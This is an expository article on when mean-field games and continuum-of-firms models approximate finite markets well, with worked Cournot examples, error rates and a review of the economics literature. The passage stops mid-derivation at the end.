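# When a continuum of firms is a poor model of a finite market: errors and corrections in mean-field games

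## Replacing many firms by a continuum

A mean-field game models competition among a very large number of participants, each of whom responds to the population as a whole and not to any particular rival. Economists use such games to study industries with many firms. They replace the actual firms, whether 20 or 2,000, with a continuum, an idealised population like the points on a line, in which each firm has zero weight and only the distribution of firms matters. This makes the equations far easier to solve, but real industries have finitely many firms, so the solution is an approximation whose accuracy varies a good deal from market to market. In *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) found that a closely related approximation worked well in one computed example where the four largest firms held nearly the whole market, but failed in another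 until the industry had more than a thousand firms.

### The game among N firms

Weintraub and colleagues model an industry of $N$ firms that compete by improving their products. They describe each firm by a whole number, its quality level, which could also represent productivity or capacity. In each period, a firm earns a profit that rises with its own quality and falls as its rivals' quality rises, and it decides how much to invest. Investment makes a higher level next period more likely, but research projects and marketing campaigns sometimes fail. The full model also lets firms enter and leave, but we fix $N$ here to keep the definitions short.

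Write $x_t^i$ for the quality of firm $i$ in period $t$, $a_t^i$ for its investment, $d$ for the cost of a unit of investment and $\zeta_t^i$ for the firm's luck. Quality then moves according to

$$x_{t+1}^i = \max\big(0,\; x_t^i + w(a_t^i, \zeta_{t+1}^i)\big),$$

where the function $w$ turns money and luck into steps up or down. Let $\mu_t^N$ be the distribution of the industry, that is, the fraction of firms at each level. With a discount factor $\beta$ below one, firm $i$ wants to maximise

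$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \beta^t \big(\pi(x_t^i, \mu_t^N) - d\,a_t^i\big)\Big].$$

Profit $\pi$ depends here on the fractions rather than the counts, which amounts to assuming that the number of customers grows in proportion to the number of firms.

Five firms at levels 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 give a distribution with two fifths at level 1, two fifths at level 2 and one fifth at level 4. If one firm climbs from level 2 to level 3, it moves a fifth of the distribution. In an industry of 500 firms, the same climb moves one five-hundredth.

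A strategy $\alpha^i$ is a rule for choosing investment. Take a proposed list of strategies, one per firm, and ask how much firm $i$ could add to its payoff by leaving its own while all the others keep to theirs:

$$G_i = \sup_{b}\, J_i(\alpha^1,\dots,\alpha^{i-1}, b, \alpha^{i+1},\dots,\alpha^N) - J_i(\alpha^1,\dots,\alpha^N).$$

This is the deviation gain. The list is a Nash equilibrium if every firm's deviation gain is zero, and an approximate (or epsilon-) Nash equilibrium if no firm's gain exceeds a small number $\varepsilon$.

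Open-loop and feedback strategies generally lead to different equilibria. An open-loop strategy sets a firm's investment based on the date and the random shocks, regardless of what rivals do. A feedback (or closed-loop) strategy sets it based on the current quality levels of all firms. Suppose firm 1 doubles its research budget and reaches level 5. Under open-loop strategies, its rivals continue as planned. Under feedback strategies, they adjust to its new level, and firm 1 has to consider their responses before it spends the money. *Non-asymptotic convergence rates for mean-field games* (2021) makes the same distinction and adds that in most games players do respond to the positions of the participants.

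Industrial economists mostly work with a demanding version of the feedback idea, Markov perfect equilibrium. Firms react only to the current state of the industry, with no memory of who did what earlier, and their common strategy $\alpha$ must be optimal from every state. If $V(x,s\,;b,\alpha)$ is the value of a firm at level $x$ that faces rivals in state $s$, plays $b$ itself and expects the others to play $\alpha$, the condition is

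$$\sup_b V(x,s\,;b,\alpha) = V(x,s\,;\alpha,\alpha) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } s.$$

"All $s$" includes states that the industry almost never visits, and covering them all makes the exact policy hard to compute. Weintraub and colleagues estimated that storing this policy for an industry of just 20 firms with 40 quality levels would take more than 20 million gigabytes. Twenty interchangeable firms can occupy 40 levels in $\binom{59}{20} \approx 2.8\times10^{15}$ ways, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes about 22 million gigabytes. Most industries have more than 20 firms, so they would need even more storage with the same number of quality levels.

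Firms also may not behave as Markov perfect equilibrium assumes. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub list plausibility, along with computation, as an obstacle to using this equilibrium concept when there are many players. If tracking every competitor is costly and adds little to profit, a firm may do better to follow a simple rule, and the simple model may then describe its behavior better than the exact one.

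### The mean-field loop

In a mean-field game, one representative firm stands for all firms and cannot change the distribution it faces. The modeller solves the game by repeating two steps.

Start with a guess for the whole future path of the distribution, $m = (m_0, m_1, m_2, \dots)$. The representative firm takes this path as given, as it might take the weather, and finds its best reply:

$$\alpha_m \in \arg\max_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\beta^t\big(\pi(x_t, m_t) - d\,\alpha(t,x_t)\big)\Big].$$

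Now let every firm in the continuum use $\alpha_m$, and work out the distribution that results:

$$\Phi(m)_t = \text{Law}\big(x_t^{\alpha_m}\big),$$

meaning the probabilities with which a firm that follows $\alpha_m$ is at each level at time $t$. With a continuum of firms those probabilities are also the fractions of the population. If $\Phi(m) = m$, the guess has reproduced itself, and $\alpha_m$ together with $m$ is a mean-field equilibrium. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large population stochastic dynamic games*, call the two steps the best response map and the measure-flow inducing map, and look for a fixed point of the two combined.

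A toy model illustrates the loop. Each firm sells a basic product and gets one attempt at upgrading it. Spending $a^2$ buys a probability $a$ of success, and success earns a premium of $1-m$, where $m$ is the share of firms that have upgraded. The firm maximises $a(1-m)-a^2$, so its best reply is $a=(1-m)/2$, and if all firms reply this way, the share that upgrade is also $(1-m)/2$. A guess of $m=0.6$ gives 0.2, which gives 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.35, and the values converge to one third, where guess and result agree. The loop does not always converge. If the upgrade costs $a^2/2$ instead, the best reply is $1-m$, and a guess of 0.2 makes the loop alternate between 0.8 and 0.2. An equilibrium still exists at one half, but the modeller has to find it another way.

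A mean-field game may have several equilibria or none (Fischer, 2014, *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*). The toy model has exactly one because crowding makes upgrading less attractive. The general form of this property is the monotonicity condition, which the usual uniqueness theorems assume.

The continuum greatly simplifies a firm's strategy. In the industry with 40 levels, a mean-field strategy is a list of 40 investment figures for each date, whether the industry has 20 firms or 20,000.

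### Where the assumption comes from

The continuum entered economics through the theory of perfect competition. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, pointed out that economists assumed no single trader affects prices, yet used models with finitely many traders, where each one must have some effect. With a continuum the effect is zero, because changing a function at one point leaves its integral unchanged. Aumann proved that the competitive outcomes in such a market are exactly the ones that no group of traders could improve on by dealing only among themselves. The result is false for any finite number of traders. He defended the continuum by analogy with fluid mechanics, which treats water as continuous although it consists of molecules. He acknowledged that a firm like General Motors is too large to treat this way, and for markets with such firms he suggested a mixed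 model, part continuum and part individually significant traders.

Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) applied the idea to games, extending Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players. It also showed that, under a restriction on payoffs, an equilibrium exists in which no player randomises. These games did not unfold over time. Jovanovic and Rosenthal (1988) added time with their anonymous sequential games, where each player's situation changes from period to period. According to *Anonymous sequential games with aggregate uncertainty* (Bergin and Bernhardt, 1989), the 1988 existence proof covers the case where the distribution of players evolves without randomness. The 1989 paper allows common shocks, which are random events that affect all players at once.

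*Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (Hopenhayn, 1992) is the standard reference for industries. In its model, a continuum of firms takes prices as given, each firm's productivity changes randomly over time, unproductive firms exit, and new firms pay to enter. In the data Hopenhayn cites, over forty percent of manufacturing firms disappeared within five years. In the model's steady state, this turnover continues while prices, total output and the distribution of firm sizes stay constant.

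The mathematicians Lasry and Lions borrowed the name "mean field" from physics. In a short note in 2006, they derived the equations from Nash equilibria among $N$ players as $N$ goes to infinity. *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007) surveyed the approach with examples from economics and finance. Huang and colleagues, working in engineering, independently reached the same construction. They noted that game theorists had studied large populations for decades, but mostly in static models.

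Economists who use a continuum of firms usually want each firm's independent luck to average out across the continuum. Kenneth Judd showed in 1985 that ordinary integration does not justify this, because a function that assigns an independent draw to every point on a line is generally too irregular to integrate. Uhlig (1996), in *A law of large numbers for large economies*, pointed out that if the draws did average out over every stretch of the line, almost every firm must have drawn exactly the mean, so there would be no luck. Uhlig instead defines the average over the continuum as the limit of finite averages in mean square, which requires only a calculation of variances. Hopenhayn addresses the problem in a footnote by letting firms that are close together on the line have correlated luck. The problem matters less for a finite market, because the average of $N$ independent draws with variance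 $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/N$, and proving this does not require a continuum. Uhlig also thought it more fruitful to treat the continuum as an approximation to a finite economy than the reverse.

### What disappears in the continuum

Replacing $N$ firms with a continuum removes each firm's influence on the market, the sampling noise in the distribution of firms, and the possibility that rivals notice and respond to a single firm's actions.

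Own influence is the effect of a firm's action on the market aggregate. In the toy game with $N$ firms, a firm that upgrades raises the upgraded share by $1/N$, which lowers its own premium. Firms know this, so they try slightly less hard. The equilibrium probability is $(N-1)/(3N-1)$ instead of one third. It is 0.2 with two firms, 0.31 with ten, and 0.331 with a hundred.

Sampling noise is the random gap between the actual distribution of $N$ firms and the predicted one. If ten firms each upgrade with probability one third, the share that upgrades has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a share of 20 or 50 percent would not be unusual. With a thousand firms, the standard deviation is about 0.015. In the toy model, this noise does not bias the expected premium, because the premium is linear in the share and high and low draws cancel on average. They would not cancel if the profit function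 were curved. Unlike sampling noise, common shocks do not average out however many firms there are, so a modeller who expects them has to include them in the mean-field game explicitly.

A continuum also removes rivals' reactions, which is easier to overlook. Weintraub and colleagues recall an old puzzle: with finitely many players, others can detect a deviation, so rewards and punishments can sustain behaviour that would otherwise unravel, but in a continuum nobody can detect what a single player does. Uhlig gives an example in which people want to insure each other against swings in income. Each person's income is private, but the average is public. They agree that everyone announces an income and then receives or pays the difference from the average. If the announcements don't match the known average, everyone pays a large fine, and the money is destroyed. With any finite number of people,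 one lie shifts the announced average and triggers the fine, so each person does best to be honest as long as the others are. In the continuum, one lie doesn't change the average, so the scheme fails. In the finite economy it keeps working however many people are added, provided that they can still measure the average exactly.

Players' reactions can matter even when no one intends to punish. *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (Lacker, 2018) identifies these reactions as the central difficulty with feedback strategies, because one player's change can have an outsized effect on the distribution through everyone else's responses. The proof works by showing that, on average, not too many players can be this influential at the same time.

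### Two questions about the limit

A mean-field game can be a good model of a finite market in two senses, which Cecchin and Fischer (2017) call approximation and convergence in *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games*.

The approximation question is whether the mean-field strategy is nearly optimal in the finite game, meaning that the deviation gain is small when all $N$ firms use it. In the toy game with ten firms, if the other nine upgrade with probability one third, a firm does best to upgrade with probability 0.3. This raises its payoff from 0.0889 to 0.09, a gain of just over one percent. For games with a finite number of states, such as quality levels, Cecchin and Fischer prove under mild conditions that the deviation gain goes to zero as $N$ grows, for both open-loop and feedback strategies. Fischer notes that approximation is the practical question because the finite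 game is usually the one of interest and nobody can solve it directly.

Conversely, convergence means that the equilibria of the finite game approach a mean-field equilibrium as $N$ grows. In the toy model they do, since $(N-1)/(3N-1)$ tends to one third. But approximation does not imply convergence. The mean-field strategy may be nearly optimal when everyone uses it, while the firms are playing a quite different equilibrium. Lacker and Le Flem (2021), in *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise*, give the standard warning that players who can observe one another's actions can punish deviations, which produces a large set of finite-game equilibria that the mean-field limit misses.

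Convergence has also been harder to prove. Results for open-loop strategies were fairly complete by the mid-2010s. For feedback strategies, the first general proofs required the mean-field equilibrium to be unique, which is uncommon in game theory. Lacker removed that requirement in 2018 for games without common shocks, and Lacker and Le Flem then did the same for games with them. In both papers, independent noise in each player's state rules out the punishment schemes. These more general results require a looser notion of mean-field equilibrium, in which the path of the distribution may be random even without an outside shock. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, had already raised the question of whether open-loop and feedback equilibria have the same limit when players are small. Lacker's results support the common belief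 that they do, though he mentions a solvable game with abrupt interactions where the limits differ. Work on the problem continues, and *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of control* (2025) still sets up the open-loop and closed-loop games separately.

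## Choosing which error to measure, with a worked Cournot example

In the upgrading game with ten firms, the continuum model overstates the equilibrium probability of upgrading by about 7 percent, yet a firm that follows the continuum strategy gives up only about 1 percent of its payoff. In other markets such measures of error differ much more, and some errors shrink as the number of firms grows while others don't. Two simple models of Cournot competition show why. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Both models last a single period, so there is no investment and no reaction by rivals.

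### Example A: everyone sells the same good

Suppose $N$ firms make an identical good at unit cost $c$, and the price depends on average output:

$$p = a - \frac{b}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N q_j .$$

If firm $i$ makes one more unit, it earns the markup $p-c$ on that unit but lowers the price of everything it sells by $b/N$. It stops expanding when the two effects balance, at $p-c = (b/N)\,q_i$. When all firms do this,

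$$q_N = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{a-c}{b}, \qquad p_N - c = \frac{a-c}{N+1}.$$

In the continuum a firm has no effect on the price, so the markup is zero and average output is $q^* = (a-c)/b$.

With $a=\$20$, $c=\$10$ and $b=1$, the continuum price is \$10 and each firm makes 10 units. With ten firms, each makes 9.09 units and the price is \$10.91. The continuum model understates the price by about 8 percent, which may be good enough for forecasting prices. But the model is useless for studying markups, because it sets them to zero for every $N$.

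Each firm earns a profit of $N(a-c)^2/\big(b(N+1)^2\big)$, which is \$8.26 with ten firms and \$0.98 with a hundred, and goes to zero as in the continuum model. But the combined profit of all $N$ firms is \$82.6 with ten firms and \$98.0 with a hundred, and it tends to $(a-c)^2/b$, or \$100. Using the continuum to estimate the industry's tax bill would give zero, and adding firms would not improve the estimate.

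The welfare error is much smaller. Each firm produces $q^*/(N+1)$ less than the efficient output, and the lost units were worth between zero and $(a-c)/(N+1)$ more than they cost. The welfare loss per firm is the area of a triangle with these two amounts as base and height. This is $1/(N+1)^2$ of the greatest possible surplus, or 0.8 percent with ten firms. A similar squared relation appears in *double auctions*, where buyers and sellers both submit bids. With $m$ traders on each side, *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* finds that traders misreport their values by an amount of order $1/m$, while the inefficiency is of order $1/m^2$.

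Now consider the deviation gain. If all the other firms make $q^*$, a firm that makes $q$ earns

$$\frac{1}{N}\,(a-c-bq)\,q .$$

This profit is zero at $q=q^*$. The best reply is $(a-c)/(2b)$, half the continuum output, and it earns $(a-c)^2/(4bN)$. With a hundred firms, a firm that halves its output gains 25 cents. As $N$ grows, the gain from deviating goes to zero, but the best reply stays 50 percent below the continuum output.

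The 25-cent deviation gain is about a quarter of the 98 cents each firm earns in the actual equilibrium among a hundred firms. The ratio of the deviation gain to equilibrium profit is $(N+1)^2/(4N^2)$, which falls from 30 percent at $N=10$ towards a limit of 25 percent as $N$ grows. A theorem stating that the deviation gain goes to zero is therefore correct here, but a manager would not regard the gain as negligible.

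### Example B: each firm has its own product

Let production be free, and let firm $i$ receive the price

$$p_i = 1 - q_i - e\,\bar q, \qquad \bar q = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N q_j ,$$

where $e$ measures how closely the products compete. The average includes the firm's own output. The firm's optimum satisfies $1-2q_i-e\bar q-(e/N)q_i=0$, which gives

$$q_N = \frac{1}{2+e+e/N}, \qquad q^* = \frac{1}{2+e}.$$

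The continuum overstates output by the fraction $e/\big(N(2+e)\big)$, an error regular enough to correct for. With $e=1$ this is 3.3 percent at $N=10$ and 0.33 percent at $N=100$. If the others make $q^*$, the best reply is lower by $e\,q^*/\big(2(N+e)\big)$, and the deviation gain is

$$\frac{e^2 (q^*)^2}{4N(N+e)},$$

which falls as $1/N^2$. The table compares the two examples, with $a=20$, $c=10$ and $b=1$ in A, and $e=1$ in B. Except in the last two rows, a plus sign means that the continuum overstates the value in the finite game.

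| Measure | A, 10 firms | A, 100 firms | B, 10 firms | B, 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | +10% | +1% | +3.3% | +0.33% |
| Price | −8.3% | −0.98% | −6.1% | −0.66% |
| Profit per firm | −100% | −100% | −2.9% | −0.33% |
| Total surplus | +0.83% | +0.01% | +1.7% | +0.17% |
| Distance from continuum output to best reply | 50% | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Deviation gain as a share of equilibrium profit | 30% | 25.5% | 0.22% | 0.0025% |

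The continuum approximates Example B better than Example A on most rows, but not on surplus. In A the continuum outcome is efficient, so the first few units of lost output are worth barely more than they cost to produce. In B each firm keeps some power over the price of its own product even in the continuum, where the price is one third and production costs nothing. Each lost unit therefore reduces surplus by about a third, and the surplus error shrinks only as $1/N$.

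The error also depends on whether the average includes the firm itself. *A Maximum Principle approach to deterministic Mean Field Games of Control* (Graewe, Horst and Sircar, 2021) uses almost the same demand but averages over only the other $N-1$ firms. The firm's condition is then $1-2q_i-e\,\bar q_{-i}=0$, where $\bar q_{-i}$ is the average of the others. Equilibrium output is $1/(2+e)$ for every $N$, so the continuum model is exact even with two firms. In Example B, with two firms and $e=1$, the continuum model overstates output by 17 percent.

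Both definitions are valid, but they describe different demand curves. In B, a firm's own output lowers its price more when there are fewer firms. Anyone fitting a model to a real market has to decide which curve is more realistic. For a homogeneous good it must be B, because the firm's own output is part of the supply that sets the price.

### Why the two examples differ

Near its peak, a firm's payoff looks like a parabola, and in these examples it is exactly one. Suppose that at the continuum output the payoff still slopes downward at rate $s$, and that its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is $\kappa$. Then

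$$\text{distance to best reply} = \frac{s}{\kappa}, \qquad \text{deviation gain} = \frac{s^2}{2\kappa}.$$

The slope $s$ comes from a firm's own influence on the price, which the continuum leaves out. It is $(a-c)/N$ in A and $e\,q^*/N$ in B, so it shrinks as $1/N$ in both. The curvature is $2+2e/N$ in B, which stays above 2. In A it is $2b/N$, which shrinks as fast as the slope, so the best reply gets no closer to the continuum output as $N$ grows. In the limit the payoff in A is completely flat, because a price-taking firm that earns nothing per unit makes zero profit at any output.

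Product differentiation is not essential to this. Give the firms in A a rising marginal cost, $c+kq$, and the continuum output becomes $q^*=(a-c)/(b+k)$. The deviation gain is then

$$\frac{b^2 (q^*)^2}{2N(kN+2b)}.$$

With $k=0$ this is the gain in Example A, and with $k=2$ and $b=e$ it is the gain in Example B. For $k$ between these values, the gain falls roughly as $1/N$ while $N$ is well below $2b/k$, and roughly as $1/N^2$ once $N$ is well above it. If $b=1$ and $k=0.02$, the change happens at around 100 firms, so an industry of 30 firms with nearly constant costs behaves like Example A, although a limit theorem would give the rate in Example B.

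A small deviation gain $G$ guarantees only that a firm's output is within $\sqrt{2G/\kappa}$ of its best reply. This bound is loose even in B because of the square root. With many firms, for example, a firm that misses its best output by 10 percent loses only about 1 percent of its profit.

In A the guarantee is very weak. Suppose half the firms produce nothing and the other half produce $2q^*$. Average output is then $q^*$ and the price equals cost. A firm producing nothing cannot gain by starting to produce, and a firm producing $2q^*$ can gain at most $(a-c)^2/(bN)$ by cutting back. This is therefore an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, with $\varepsilon$ as small as we like for large enough $N$, yet every firm's output differs from the continuum output by $q^*$.

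The price in that example is still exactly right. More generally, if all firms in A make the same amount and none can gain more than $\varepsilon$, the markup is at most $(a-c)/N + 2\sqrt{b\varepsilon/N}$, because at a larger markup any firm could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by expanding. A small deviation gain therefore constrains the price much more tightly than the division of output among firms. For firms that set prices instead of quantities, Dixon (1987), in *Approximate Bertrand Equilibria in a Replicated Industry*, proves that every approximate equilibrium is nearly competitive if $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the industry large enough. The result depends on how customers turn to other sellers when one sells out.

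### More firms, or more firms and more customers

Both examples assume that demand grows with the number of firms. The older approach holds demand fixed, with $p=a-b\sum_j q_j$, and lets more firms share it. In Example A this changes neither the markup nor the percentage loss of welfare, but combined profit becomes $N(a-c)^2/\big(b(N+1)^2\big)$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. The deviation gain becomes $(a-c)^2/(4bN^2)$, so it falls as $1/N^2$ instead of $1/N$. It falls faster only because each firm is smaller. The gain is still about a quarter of the firm's profit, so the incentive to deviate is no weaker relative to profit. Rates for errors measured in money are therefore hard to compare across papers unless the papers scale demand the same way.

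The scaling can also determine whether firms could work out the equilibrium. In *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, Borgers and Janssen (1995) suppose that each firm rules out any output that is less profitable than some other output, whatever its rivals do. Each firm then rules out more outputs on the assumption that its rivals have done the same, and so on. They recall earlier results by Bernheim and Basu showing that, with fixed demand and enough firms, every output from zero up to the monopoly level survives this process, although the Nash equilibrium converges to perfect competition.

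Borgers and Janssen then let the numbers of firms and customers grow together, with rising marginal costs. In a large market, a single output survives if and only if the *cobweb* process converges from every starting point. In that process, firms supply whatever would be most profitable at the last price, and their output determines the next price. With marginal cost $c+kq$, an excess of one unit in average output lowers the price by $b$ and next period's average output by $b/k$, so the process converges when $b<k$. If demand stays fixed as the number of firms $N$ grows, one extra unit from every firm lowers the price by $Nb$ and next period's average output by $Nb/k$, so the process stops converging once $N$ is large enough.

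The cobweb is the mean-field loop for a one-period market. If the loop oscillates, the algorithm has trouble finding the equilibrium, and real firms may too. The error formulas above assume that the firms find it.

### Unequal firms and the effective number

Real firms differ in size, so $N$ is often the wrong number to put into these formulas. Let firm $i$ have unit cost $c_i$ and market share $s_i$, and let $\eta$ be the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by one percent. For any downward-sloping inverse demand $P(Q)$, the firm's condition is $P-c_i=-P'(Q)\,q_i$. Dividing by the price gives

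$$\frac{P-c_i}{P} = \frac{s_i}{\eta}.$$

Larger firms therefore have larger margins. Weighting each margin by the firm's market share and adding up,

$$\sum_i s_i\,\frac{P-c_i}{P} = \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_i s_i^2 = \frac{\text{HHI}}{\eta}.$$

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, or HHI. With $N$ equal firms it is $1/N$, so $1/\text{HHI}$ is the *effective number* of firms, meaning the number of equal firms that would have the same average margin at the same elasticity. A market with one firm at 40 percent and sixty at 1 percent has an HHI of 0.166, so its average margin is about the same as that of a market with six equal firms.

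*Welfare Losses under Cournot Competition* (Corchón Díaz, 2006) gives market shares for the eight largest sellers of gasoline in Spain, of which the two largest have 41 and 17.8 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is about 0.21, so the effective number of firms is a little under five. A market with five equal firms and linear demand would lose about 3 percent of the possible surplus, but the actual shares imply a loss of more than 28 percent.

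The difference arises because Cournot markets waste surplus in two ways, as the textbook chapter *17.2 Cournot Industry Performance* points out: price exceeds marginal cost, and high-cost firms produce some of the output. Firms with equal costs avoid the second kind of waste. In Corchón Díaz's model, unequal shares can only come from unequal costs, and the ideal is for the lowest-cost firm to supply everyone. That demanding ideal makes the loss look large if the leader's share really comes from location or brand. Still, the effective number of firms is a guide to margins, not welfare. For a given leading share, a higher HHI even means a smaller loss in this model.

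A correct price can also hide an unequal market. Vijay Adithya C and Narayanan (2025), in *Cournot Equilibrium at the Limit*, hold demand fixed and let firms have different unit costs. As the number of firms grows, the price tends to a value $r$ exactly when the average unit cost does. Suppose $a-r$ is \$10, $b$ is 1, and all firms have unit cost $r$ except one that produces \$3 more cheaply. The price tends to $r$, as a continuum of ordinary firms would predict, but the cheap firm keeps 30 percent of sales and a markup of \$3 on each unit. The effective number never rises above about 11. (The paper's separate condition for an equilibrium with infinitely many firms is incomplete, because it omits the requirement that their outputs add up to demand. If all unit costs are equal the condition holds, but there is no equilibrium.)

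### What the limit theorems require

Mas-Colell's survey, *The Cournotian foundations of Walrasian equilibrium theory* (1982), starts from the fact that standard theory assumes firms take prices as given and does not explain why. The limit theorems are meant to explain this by modelling firms that recognise their influence on the price and finding when that influence disappears.

The best-known result on free entry is Novshek's 1980 theorem, which Novshek and Sonnenschein (1987) restate and explain in *General Equilibrium with Free Entry*. An unlimited number of firms can enter, and each has a U-shaped average cost curve that is lowest at the *efficient scale*. The theorem is about the limit as the efficient scale shrinks relative to demand. Under mild regularity conditions, an output is the limit of Cournot equilibria with entry if and only if, at that output, price equals minimum average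 cost and demand slopes downward.

Part of the proof also gives an error bound. Let $Y^*$ be demand at a price equal to minimum average cost, and let $\alpha$ be the efficient scale. No active firm makes a loss, so total output $Y$ cannot exceed $Y^*$. No outsider can profit by entering at efficient scale, so $Y+\alpha$ cannot be less than $Y^*$. With downward-sloping demand, therefore,

$$Y^*-\alpha \;\le\; Y \;\le\; Y^*.$$

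If an efficient plant supplies 2 percent of the market, total output is within 2 percent of the competitive level. An analyst can use this bound without solving the game or counting the firms. The harder part of the theorem shows that an equilibrium exists when firms are small enough.

The bound is of no use when the entry cost is a fixed sum $F$ and marginal cost is constant, because average cost then falls forever and there is no finite efficient scale. Example A shows what happens instead. Let the market be $S$ times its basic size, with price $a-bQ/S$, and let firms enter until profit just covers $F$. If we ignore the fact that the number of firms $n$ must be whole,

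$$n+1=(a-c)\sqrt{\frac{S}{bF}}, \qquad p-c=\sqrt{\frac{bF}{S}}.$$

With the earlier numbers and an entry cost of \$25, a market of size 100 supports 19 firms with a markup of 50 cents. A market four times as large supports only 39 firms, and the markup falls by half. Novshek (1983), in *Perfectly Competitive Markets as the Limits of Cournot Markets*, makes the same comparison in general terms. If firm size relative to the market is $\alpha$, the error in total output is of order $\alpha$ with U-shaped costs and of order $\sqrt\alpha$ with a fixed cost and constant marginal cost.

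Entry costs also make the welfare error much larger. The combined profit that refused to vanish in Example A now pays for entry, and since one firm could serve the whole market at constant marginal cost, nearly all of that spending is waste. Corchón Díaz calculates that with linear demand the loss can reach

$$\frac{2n-1}{n^2+2n-1}$$

of the possible surplus, or roughly $2/n$. For 19 firms this is 9.3 percent, against 0.25 percent when entry is free of charge. The loss still goes to zero as the number of firms grows, even though the efficient number stays at one.

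The shape of demand matters too, though less. Without entry costs, Corchón Díaz computes the loss for inverse demand curves of the form $A-bx^{\theta}$, where $x$ is total output, and finds the exponent that makes it largest for each number of firms. This worst-case loss is 4.4 percent with five firms and 2.2 percent with ten, so doubling the number of firms halves it, whereas with linear demand the same doubling cuts the loss to less than a third. The loss therefore falls at the rate $1/N^2$ for a given demand curve, but when the curve is unknown, the worst-case loss falls at a rate closer to $1/N$.

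Novshek's 1983 paper drops the requirement that firms be alike and allows average cost curves of almost any shape. It still requires smooth demand and finite markets that approach the continuum smoothly. These requirements exclude, for example, a market where one firm could always serve everyone at constant cost.

The assumption of smooth demand matters. Suppose there are $N$ customers who each want exactly one unit and will pay up to \$20 for it, and $N$ firms with a unit cost of \$10. If each firm makes one unit, the market clears at any price up to \$20, so suppose the price settles at \$20. A firm that makes less loses sales, and a firm that makes slightly more creates a surplus that drives the price to zero. No firm wants to change its output, so the price can stay at \$20 even with a million firms, while the continuum model predicts \$10. Each firm's influence on the price has not faded,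 because a tiny increase in its output still causes a large drop in price.

Kevin Roberts studied failures of this kind for whole economies in *The Limit Points of Monopolistic Competition* (1980). According to Bejan and Bidian's summary in *Ownership Structure and Efficiency in Large Economies* (2009), monopoly profits and inefficiency can persist among arbitrarily many small firms if the equilibria approach a *critical* equilibrium of the limit economy. This is roughly an equilibrium where prices respond without bound to small changes in quantities. Such equilibria are exceptional in standard models, but a market with very inelastic demand and tight capacity can come close to one, and then $N$ has to be very large before the limit is a useful approximation.

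Bejan and Bidian describe another failure, which does not depend on the shape of demand. In their example, each firm can turn one good into another, one for one, up to a capacity of 1. A price-taking firm would produce at full capacity. A single firm run in the interest of its owner, who also buys both goods, produces only about 0.3, because producing more moves prices against the owner. If the economy is copied $n$ times and each owner keeps one firm, production per firm rises towards full capacity as $n$ grows. If all the owners instead hold equal shares in all the firms, production per firm can stay at about 0.3 for every $n$. A firm's effect on prices and each owner's stake in its profit both shrink as $1/n$, so the balance between them does not change. The result relies on the strong assumption that managers serve their shareholders' interests as consumers and investors instead of simply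 maximising profit. Where that assumption holds, the number of firms would not reveal the problem.

Most of these results concern markets without uncertainty, where the only error comes from ignoring each firm's influence on the price. *Private Information, Strategic Behavior, and Efficiency in Cournot Markets* (Vives 2002) studies markets in which each firm has a cost that only it knows. Market power then moves prices by order $1/n$, and private information moves them by order $1/\sqrt n$. If the constants are similar, a market of 100 firms has a price error of about 1 percent from treating firms as price takers and about 10 percent from treating their costs as public knowledge. An analyst who checks only whether firms are small enough to be treated as price takers may therefore miss the larger error.

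## How fast the error shrinks in dynamic games

Vives's two rates, $1/n$ for market power and $1/\sqrt n$ for private information, have counterparts in dynamic games. A firm's own influence on the market changes its best strategy by order $1/N$, and sampling noise moves the distribution of firms by order $1/\sqrt N$. But sampling noise often lowers firms' payoffs much less than its size suggests, because the gains from good luck partly offset the losses from bad luck.

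### What sampling noise costs

Suppose a firm's payoff is $f(m)$ when a share $m$ of firms has upgraded, and the actual share is $m+Z/\sqrt N$, where the noise $Z$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If $f$ is smooth,

$$\mathbb{E}\,f\Big(m+\frac{Z}{\sqrt N}\Big) = f(m)+\frac{f''(m)\,\sigma^2}{2N}+\dots$$

The term of order $1/\sqrt N$ drops out because the noise averages zero, and what remains is of order $1/N$.

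A kink prevents this cancellation. In the upgrading game, success earns a premium of $1-m$ and the continuum share is one third. Suppose a regulator caps the premium at two thirds. The continuum equilibrium doesn't change, but it is now exactly at the point where the cap begins to bind. A share above one third lowers the premium, but a share below one third can't raise it. Ignoring each firm's own influence on the share, the expected premium is about $0.19/\sqrt N$ below two thirds, which is 0.019 with 100 firms and 0.0019 with 10,000. If the premium curved smoothly, like $1-m^2$, noise around the same share would lower the expected premium by only $0.22/N$, or 0.0022 with 100 firms and 0.00002 with 10,000.

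A firm that ignores the shortfall loses less than the shortfall. If the premium is lower by $\delta$, the best probability of success is lower by $\delta/2$, and a firm that doesn't adjust forgoes $\delta^2/4$. With 100 firms, this is less than 0.1% of its payoff. But if the firm had to choose between a guaranteed upgrade at a cost of two thirds and no upgrade, it could lose the full shortfall of 0.019. In this example, then, a loss of order $1/\sqrt N$ requires an all-or-nothing decision as well as a kink.

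### Why a mean-field strategy is nearly optimal

The theorems on approximation mostly share one short argument. Let $J^N(b)$ be the payoff of a firm that plays $b$ while its $N-1$ rivals keep to the mean-field strategy $\alpha$, and let $J^\infty(b)$ be the payoff of $b$ against the predicted distribution. Then

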